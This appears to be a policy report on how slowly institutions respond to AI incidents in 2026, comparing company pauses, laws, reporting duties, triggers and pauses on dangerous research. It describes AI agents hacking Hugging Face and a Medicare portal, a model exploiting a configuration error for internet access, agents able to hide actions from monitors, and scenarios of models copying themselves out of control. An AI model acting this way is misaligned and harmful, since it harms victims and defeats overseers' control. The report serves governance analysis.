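Companies stopped work much faster than governments made rules. In an August post, OpenAI said that "immediately following" the Hugging Face incident it had stopped running its most capable models on research computers for some tasks, including ones that could involve executing code. OpenAI made the connection to the attack on 20 July, so it could not have stopped in response any earlier. On 25 July it halted all work on the research model mainly responsible.

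On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident, the public learned that the company had paused training. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned runs. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the training run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened. If that is right, OpenAI had become much better at detecting trouble since the summer, and the delay now came mainly from deciding to stop.

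The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. This is a sensible test, but the evidence that it was safe to resume came from OpenAI, which had an interest in resuming.

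In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

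Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outside parties and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. As with OpenAI's pause, most of what the public knows about this one comes from the company.

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its operators' limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted at an earlier stage than in most of the responses in this section, before any customer had used the model. But a model withheld from customers can still do damage when the company uses it internally. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was also internal.

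These decisions took days, partly because very few people had to agree to them. The same people can reverse them. No law required either of OpenAI's pauses, and no outside body had to approve the restart.

### How long the law takes

The European Union's AI Act has the longest timetable of the major AI laws:

| Date | Step | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
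| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 2.6 |
| August 2024 | Law enters into force | 3.3 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | 7.3 |

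The technology changed while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, which suits a program that ranks job applicants but not a model that can rank applicants, write software and answer medical questions. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted making these rules binding, partly to protect their own AI companies. GPT-4 had been released that March, during the negotiations. Between then and the spring before enforcement began, the longest time horizon METR had measured (the length of tasks AI can complete, in human working time) grew at least 270-fold.

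On 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and to fine them. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so the new powers probably would not have covered an attack carried out mainly by an unreleased prototype.

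The last two dates in the table used to be August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The EU took more than three years to pass the law and about eight months to delay part of it, but the amendment was narrower and everyone had to decide by a fixed date. The postponement makes little difference to the risk of losing control of AI, because the high-risk duties concern harms from particular uses, such as unfair hiring decisions or faulty medical equipment.

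In the United States, Congress has passed no comparable law, and presidents have relied on executive orders. A president can sign an order without waiting for Congress, but it mostly directs federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Trump signed his own AI order in June 2026, which a later president could revoke just as easily.

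On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The response was quick, but the accord is voluntary, so the government can't enforce it.

State legislatures have gone further. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. That law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's legislature passed a similar law in June 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois has since passed a law as well.

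California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but its definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or bodily injury, although developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them. The state sued OpenAI four months after the attack, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a centuries-old legal concept. Governments can use general laws like these to respond quickly to a new technology because nobody has to pass them first, but a court can apply them only once something has gone wrong or is about to.

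Their penalties may also be too small to matter. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI spends in a day searching its records. A court could count violations differently. An order to change how the company tests its models would matter more than the money.

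Australia went from first notice to a plan in two months. On 10 November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, including one that officials consider deadlines for reporting incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty. The government intends to introduce a law in 2027, with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

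### Why the evidence and the laws arrive late

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, offers a general explanation for slow reactions. Its second edition, published in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, while evidence about the risks takes time to gather and assess. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may have no protection when the harm arrives.

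Part of the problem is scientific, because tests before a model's release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. Developers also know a great deal about their models that they do not share, for commercial and other reasons. The pacing problem adds further delay, partly because governments have to build expertise.

The incidents of 2026 support this account, but they suggest that some of the delay is easier to avoid than the word "dilemma" implies. OpenAI's records contained evidence of the Medicare breach from the day it happened. The company could have found that evidence by checking its records, without any scientific advance, and could have sent an email about the breach without settling any dispute about AI's future.

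A more favourable reading of the delay is that many people honestly doubt the danger or want to avoid bad rules. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in November that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was "near zero". His company had just suffered the best-known AI attack so far, so he can hardly have overlooked the evidence. His business also depends on people sharing AI models freely, which strict rules could limit. Exame's article rightly notes that his figure is a personal judgement, and that studying one attack cannot produce a probability of catastrophe. The same applies to people who think the attack shows that catastrophe is likely.

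Delay has also improved some laws. If the EU had passed the AI Act as the Commission first wrote it, the law would have contained almost nothing about the models that now cause most concern. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report shaped the law he signed in 2025. Critics of the veto can reply that he was under heavy pressure from the technology industry, which may also be true, but California still used the extra year to rethink the rules.

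People who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction have good reason to argue for years over licensing its development, which explains much of the delay in legislation. Their disagreement explains very little of the delay in telling victims that they have been hacked, and is a poor reason for it, since even someone who shares Delangue's view would want to know that an agent had broken into their computers.

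### Who holds the first evidence

The first evidence of an outbreak is usually a sick patient, seen by doctors, relatives and local officials. They can talk to journalists or to one another, so WHO can hear of an outbreak before a government reports it, and then ask the government what happened. The first evidence of an AI incident may exist only in a company's files. A victim with good security may notice something, as Hugging Face did, but Hugging Face still needed OpenAI's help to identify the source. No international body has a right to question companies about AI incidents comparable to WHO's right to question governments about outbreaks.

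The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks allows seven days to detect an event and one to notify the authorities. OpenAI came close to that in the Hugging Face attack, taking nine days to discover its role and telling the victim the same day. It took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to report it. Countries often miss the target too, but AI companies can date the start of an incident more easily than health officials can, because agents leave records. Investigators could date the Medicare breach to within about an hour.

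People can also misread early evidence. The laboratory in Bunia set aside its Ebola samples after a test that could not detect the right virus, and OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. Both delays came from how people interpreted the first sign, so a reporting rule would not have helped until somebody recognised that there was something to report.

Even those who recognise a danger have reasons to keep quiet, as governments do about an outbreak when they fear travel bans. California built its lawsuit against OpenAI partly on the company's own disclosures, so a company's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safest. But the state also accuses OpenAI of concealing dozens of incidents, so silence carries a legal risk too.

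## Faster response through reporting duties, agreed triggers and standing powers

A company that keeps an AI incident quiet may or may not get into trouble for it later. A reporting law removes that doubt by setting a deadline, and the three main sets of rules allow very different amounts of time:

| Rules | What starts the clock | First report due | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
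| New York's RAISE Act | Developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | August 2025 |

The European code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

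OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal shows how much time such deadlines might save. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August and emailed Australia on 10 September. Under a similar duty, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, a five-day limit by 17 August and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. The 72-hour limit would have saved only 26 of the 84 days between the breach and the email, because most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company little reason to look for breaches.

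### What counts as an incident

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents but defines them narrowly. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer doesn't have to report it under this law before then. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The only reportable event that can come before any harm is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

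Another part of the law may give earlier warning. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The requirement covers the kind of unreleased model behind the worst incidents of 2026, but developers write the assessments themselves. They file the summaries confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, where members of the public can also report incidents.

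California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. This review doesn't include the definition of an incident, so if that definition were too narrow, the legislature would have to notice on its own.

A wider definition could also cause a small state office to miss an urgent report among hundreds of trivial ones. Requiring a short form for near misses and a full report only for serious cases would reduce this risk. Other governments may soon face the same choice, since the UK is considering a law on reporting serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

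A prompt report may still not lead to action. A student argues in an opinion column in The Progressive that California makes companies report catastrophes but gives no government body the power to act on them. This criticism leaves out fines of up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025), though fines alone wouldn't stop a dangerous system.

### Employees and embedded evaluators

Someone inside a company may recognise a danger before managers decide to report it. California therefore protects whistleblowers, though CalMatters describes the protection as covering employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem while repairing a server might not qualify. Whistleblowing can save weeks when managers are withholding bad news, but response plans can't rely on it because it depends on one person being willing to risk a career.

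Outside evaluators working inside an AI company could see the evidence as soon as its staff do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement in September 2026. Anthropic committed to it, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) calls the proposal a strong baseline but argues that governments and other companies must also agree to it.

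An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have seen the security alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but might also have misread it, as OpenAI's own staff did. If evaluators' contracts require the company's permission before they can speak to a regulator, they save little time when the company is reluctant. A company that invited evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. A law could give them the right to stay and to report to the regulator without the company's permission.

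### If-then commitments

A trigger lets people settle in advance what to do when a report arrives, which could otherwise take months of argument. In the invented 22-month response at the start of this report, deciding took three months and agreeing took six, so settling both in advance would cut the response to 13 months. A trigger saves no time if nobody has attached an action to it, as happened when asteroid 2024 YR4 met the thresholds for mission planning and the space agencies decided to wait.

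AI companies call their triggers if-then commitments. A company promises that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will have specific safeguards in place before going further. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model with this ability needed stronger protection against misuse and theft.

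Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against this threshold before releasing it in May 2025. In one trial, experts graded people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score was about 25% for people with only the internet and about 63% for those who also had the model. The result was ambiguous, because someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. But Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It could act before settling that question because it had already agreed on the rule and built the safeguards.

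Such a threshold has to be well below the truly dangerous level, or the response will come too late. If the response takes L months and the ability doubles every d months, then

threshold = dangerous level × 2<sup>−L/d</sup>

If a response takes 12 months and an AI ability doubles every four months, the threshold should be one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the company tests only every three months, the ability might grow for another three months before anyone notices, so the threshold should be about one-thirteenth. With continuous testing and a seven-month doubling time, the threshold could be 30% of the dangerous level. Nobody can measure danger this precisely, but the calculation shows why triggers are hard to defend politically. A threshold set early enough to work will look absurdly cautious when a model crosses it, and people will want to raise it.

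### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not make its safeguards adequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

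Anthropic argued that a lone pause would help less careful rivals, and it also gave two practical reasons. Tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Both reasons are plausible, and the Claude Opus 4 trial is an example of the first. Publishing a risk report is also better than pretending that an ambiguous test was conclusive.

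The main objection to the new condition is that it fails when it is most needed. Companies are under the greatest pressure to cut corners in a close race, when none of them has a significant lead. If every company adopted the same rule, a close race would continue whatever the tests showed. A promise to pause if rivals also pause, with some way to check that they have, would address the fear of losing ground without this flaw.

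Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says the companies' policies firmly commit them to halting or withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards. This is no longer true of Anthropic's policy. Mengesha also notes an earlier Anthropic proposal under which a developer could lower its safeguards if another had passed the same threshold without them. The proposal usefully disclosed how Anthropic would react to other developers, but the reaction it described was to relax safeguards.

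The old pledge may have been weaker than it looked, because Anthropic never had to make a large sacrifice to keep it. Its removal still shows a basic weakness of voluntary triggers, since the company that sets one can also remove it. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark, so outsiders can't easily tell which thresholds are strict.

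Banking has a sturdier trigger, which a bank can't rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulators have scored the world's largest banks since the 2007–08 financial crisis, and that a bank that exceeds a certain score automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital.

### Money released automatically

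Donors to the 2026 Ebola response pledged far more than they had paid out by August. Insurance could avoid this delay, because the money is already in place when an outbreak begins. The World Bank tried it after the West African epidemic of 2014–16. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which opened in 2017, sold $320 million of bonds to investors and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors earned high interest, most of it paid by Japan and Germany. If an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of the investors' money would go to poor countries.

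For Ebola, the insurance paid only if there were at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 in a second country. The Congolese epidemic of 2018–20 killed more than 2,200 people, but only a handful of them died in Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. The facility also had a cash fund with looser rules, which sent Congo about $60 million. The insurance would have paid nothing in 2026 either, since Uganda had only two deaths.

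The facility could pay out for a coronavirus only once at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak and further conditions on deaths, spread and growth had been met. On 17 April 2020 the World Bank announced that COVID-19 had met all the conditions. That was 78 days after WHO declared a PHEIC, and about 140,000 people had already died. The facility paid 64 countries a total of $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, or about $3 million each on average.

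Investors want a payout trigger that nobody can manipulate and that is rarely met. A trigger based on confirmed deaths in two countries suits them well but gives poor early warning. If deaths double every 20 days, they take about 93 days to rise from 10 to 250. An earlier trigger would cost more because it would pay out more often. If the yearly chance of a payout rose from 1 in 30 to 1 in 5, the fair premium on $100 million of cover would rise from $3.3 million to $20 million, before any profit for the investors. At that price, donors might as well hold the cash in reserve themselves.

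WHO officials can use their judgement to release up to $500,000 within 24 hours from its Contingency Fund for Emergencies. So a fund that relies on discretion can pay much faster than one that pays automatically, if it already has the money. The World Bank let its pandemic insurance expire in 2020 and abandoned plans for a successor.

### Standing powers

A government can also give officials authority in advance, so that nobody has to pass a law during the emergency. Ministers imposed England's first COVID-19 lockdown under a 1984 public health act, which let them make rules at once and seek Parliament's approval afterwards. The separate Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. Civil servants could work that quickly partly because they had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic.

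Delegated rule-making gives officials a narrower power to change the details of an existing law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The European Commission can change this figure unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. This is far quicker than passing a new law. California's officials can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

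Governments often misused emergency powers during COVID-19. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy, judged that by late 2020 about 61% of countries had taken at least one measure that was illegal, disproportionate, indefinite or unconnected to the emergency. The figure was 43% among democracies and 90% among other countries. Amanda Edgell and colleagues studied violations of democratic standards in 144 countries that year and found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer recorded deaths. The comparison is rough because death records were poor, but it is still evidence against the excuse that the abuses were needed to save lives.

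Some of the misuse came from carelessness. The Coronavirus Act gave English police powers over people who might be infectious. Prosecutors reviewed the more than 200 charges brought under those powers in the first year and found that all were wrong.

Other powers lasted too long. In March 2020 American health officials used an old public health law to let border agents expel migrants without the usual hearings. Two years later the officials decided the measure was no longer necessary, but a federal court blocked them from ending it. It continued until May 2023, by which time agents had carried out more than 2.5 million expulsions. In Hungary, the government gained the power to rule by decree in March 2020, with no fixed end date. It gave up that power in June, but declared another pandemic emergency that autumn. In May 2022, shortly before the pandemic emergency was due to end, it declared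 a new one over the war in Ukraine.

The usual safeguard is an expiry clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Most of the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers lapsed after two years, as planned. But renewal can become a formality. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring a larger majority for each extension, up to 80%, so that a small minority could end an emergency.

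South Africa's constitution requires 60% of parliament to approve a second extension of a state of emergency, a milder version of Ackerman's rule. During the pandemic, however, the government declared a state of disaster under a different law instead of a state of emergency. A minister could extend it a month at a time without a vote, and it stayed in place for 750 days. A strict expiry clause protects people only if the government has no looser law to use.

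For an AI emergency, Wilkinson and colleagues propose powers that start automatically when a stated condition is met. Officials could demand data from companies, restrict a system temporarily and call on foreign counterparts, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. A short restriction on one model is a good candidate for such a power, because a court can review it within days and lift it if officials were wrong. It would still disrupt any hospitals or banks that depended on the model, and a government could misuse it to punish a company it disliked.

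### The UN emergency platform

No international official has comparable powers over a crisis that affects many sectors at once. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an "emergency platform" for such crises, and published a detailed version in 2023. The Secretary-General would have had standing authority to bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies when a large enough shock occurred. The platform would have been temporary and could not have given states orders. At best it would have saved the time governments spend deciding who should call the meeting and who should attend.

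Some governments objected even to this, partly because they did not want the Secretary-General to decide when a crisis was large enough. The Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, recognised the need to respond better to complex global shocks but did not grant the standing authority. It asked the Secretary-General to consider how to strengthen the UN's response within existing powers and in consultation with member states. Reaching agreement therefore remains about as slow as before.

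### Plans for losing control of AI

Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing failures and include too little planning for a coordinated response to them. For example, a model might copy itself outside its developer's computers but fail to improve itself. The developer, the cloud company hosting the copy, the police and foreign governments would all have to act, and they might never have discussed such a case before.

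Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each company or agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps, such as two organisations each waiting for the other to disconnect the same computers. To discourage empty promises, companies could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their plans were met.

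Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When players were unsure how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to avoid the loss. A registry of plans might help by showing what others intend to do, but it can't remove uncertainty about where the danger lies. Companies also have reasons to resist publishing their plans, since doing so limits their freedom and lets regulators hold them to what they published, and attackers could use the details. Mengesha would therefore allow access to the plans to be restricted.

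Other proposals deal with the emergency itself. RAND, an American research organisation, has published plans for detecting a loss of control over an AI system, alerting the right people and containing the system. Wilkinson and colleagues want developers to build "kill switches" into their systems and governments to form rapid-response teams from their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

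A kill switch works only on computers that the person pressing it controls. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that people across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and no developer can recall those copies. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND considered three last resorts against a rogue system: using specialised AI to hunt it down, shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear explosions at high altitude to destroy electronics. None looked dependable, and the last two would themselves do enormous harm.

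### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules on AI close to impossible for now, and that a crisis may change this. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an earlier article in Just Security, similarly concluded that the alternative to changing the incentives was to wait for a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have draft treaties, agreed red lines and emergency contacts ready beforehand, because the opportunity after a crisis is brief. Their model is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which negotiators finished relatively quickly because a full draft had existed for years.

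Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments tightened bank rules and strengthened international supervision. They had suffered similar losses, understood the cause and already had central banks and forums to work through. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few new international rules followed. COVID-19 did far more damage than either, but Wilkinson and colleagues think it produced few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats because governments disputed its origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

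These cases only weakly support relying on a crisis. Only one of the three led to strong international rules, and the largest disaster was the least productive. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former OECD official, cites the International Energy Agency as another success. Governments founded it in November 1974, 13 months after the Arab oil embargo began. But its founders were mostly allied countries that had suffered the same shock, whereas an AI agreement would need to include rivals.

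All of these examples are also crises that the world survived. If the first AI crisis is irreversible, nobody will be able to use the draft treaties. A simple model shows what the argument requires. Suppose each crisis has a probability p of being irreversible, and each one that people survive has a probability q of leading to an effective agreement. The chance that agreement comes before an irreversible crisis is then

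(1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q)

This is 82% when p is 10% and q is 50%, but it falls to 47% when q is 10%. The first crisis is irreversible 10% of the time however good the preparations are. The model is also optimistic, because p would probably rise as AI became more capable, and an agreement would not remove the danger completely.

The incidents of 2026 give an early hint about q. Afterwards, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and American companies signed a voluntary accord. Twenty countries and the EU called for keeping AI under human control, possibly with a global oversight body, but the United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express. This response falls well short of a treaty, though it was faster than the UN's work on cybersecurity, where experts first met in 2004, agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015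 and still have no binding rules. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that the 2026 incidents did limited damage and did not hurt all the major powers equally. But a crisis large enough to do serious damage to all of them equally is also more likely to be one that people can't recover from.

Their preparations are still worth making, since governments can adopt a draft treaty before a crisis as easily as after one. One of them, Krasodomski (2026), seems to agree that there is no need to wait. *How the UK should push for safer AI* argues that Britain should use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to lead on guardrails against loss of control of AI, but accepts that it needs the support of the United States and China.

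### Measuring governance lag

Governments could check whether any of these tools was working by recording how long responses took. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, proposes measures for robots that run on general AI models. The main ones are reporting latency (how long a change takes to become reliably visible), institutional response time (how long officials then take to do something substantive) and coverage (the share of cases reported). Liu focuses mostly on jobs and also measures the time before help reaches affected workers, but the first three measures would suit AI incidents.

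When measuring response time, Liu counts a new enforceable duty or the start of a formal regulatory review as a response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. Counting the start of a review seems too generous. Australia's review of AI-related cyber risks might count as a response within weeks of OpenAI's email, although the promised law is not due until 2027. Recording both the date a review starts and the date a duty takes effect would be more informative.

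Officials could also use such measures as triggers. In one of Liu's examples, a review of a warehouse company would start if its robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu describes these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has tested them. Liu warns that companies may manipulate the indicators, and suggests outside checks and regular revision of the thresholds.

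Speed figures can mislead without coverage, the share of cases published. The nine-day reporting latency for the attack on Hugging Face looks respectable. But if California is right that OpenAI published only 27 of more than 80 cases, coverage was about a third at most, and an average latency based on the published cases would leave out the rest.

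## Slowing dangerous technology through pauses, licences and treaties

Slowing a danger can give institutions as much extra time as speeding up their response. In the earlier example, lawmakers needed three years. The length of tasks AI could complete doubled every four months, and AI reached an assumed point of no return after nine doublings, on the day their law took effect. If each doubling took five months, lawmakers would have 45 months instead of 36, the same gain as cutting nine months from the legislative process.

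People choose to develop frontier AI and to do research that makes viruses more dangerous, so they could put off the dangers this work creates. They can't slow an asteroid's approach by doing less of something, and although they can slow a natural outbreak by avoiding one another, they can't postpone its start. Putting off dangerous work is useful only if somebody uses the extra time to work on safeguards or rules.

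### Two pauses in biology

By 1974 biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. That July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, into bacteria. The request was not legally binding, but as far as anyone knows all scientists complied.

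The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions graded by risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into formal guidelines in June 1976. Two years later scientists used the technique to make human insulin, and the NIH soon began relaxing the rules.

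The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, often to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them resume. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a special review of risky proposals before funding. Reviewers examined only three projects in the next five years. The dispute over this research continued, and Donald Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

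Neither pause clearly prevented a disaster. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than Berg's group had feared, and nobody knows what the halted virus experiments would have produced. The two cases do show that scientists will sometimes stop when asked, or when their funding stops. In 1974 few laboratories had the necessary skills, none had a product to sell, and the wait was short. In 2014 one government paid for most of the American work, though its decision did not bind private or foreign laboratories.

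AI companies have products, investors and rivals, and they don't depend on government grants. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading AI company paused its training in response.

### Four designs for slowing AI

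| Design | What it would stop | Who would have to act | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Training, using or releasing a frontier model without approval | A national legislature and regulator | When the model passes its tests |
| Limit on training computation | Any training run above a set number of calculations | Every country with large data centres | When governments raise the limit |
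| Conditional pause | Work past a capability threshold | Leading companies, then their governments | When safeguards have caught up |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Development of AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work | All governments | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive recently proposed versions of two of these (Amodei, 2026). The title draws on that of a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet.

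Amodei proposes that every frontier company admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The United States and its allies would try to reach an understanding with China. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

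On 30 November Amodei turned this into an outline for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed testers would examine each frontier model for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could then block its training, internal use or release. This amounts to licensing, and because it covers internal use, it could have applied to the unreleased prototype that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under the outline, a regulator would also pause work on models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match, but Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds.

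Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports much of this, doubts that the tests and reports would restrain an unwilling company. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he can't see how to specify a risk report that such a company couldn't game. He says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own use.

The most original part of the outline is a waiting period that would bar a much more capable new model from helping to build its successors, except through safety work, for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

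The effect of a waiting period between generations of AI depends on how much each generation speeds up research. If every new model doubled the pace and took no time to build, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, so research could become 16 times as fast. With a 60-day wait, it could become 64 times as fast. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations, which is almost no limit. Real models take months to build, so the wait would matter most if building times collapsed, as they would have to in a true singularity. The power to extend the wait probably matters more than its starting length.

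The other two designs go much further. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, call for an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, inspectors and technical equipment that would let governments jointly halt frontier AI if they chose to. Barnett and Scher want governments to use it eventually, but point out that people who disagree about the halt could still agree to build the switch. The same argument supports preparing a spacecraft before anyone has found the asteroid.

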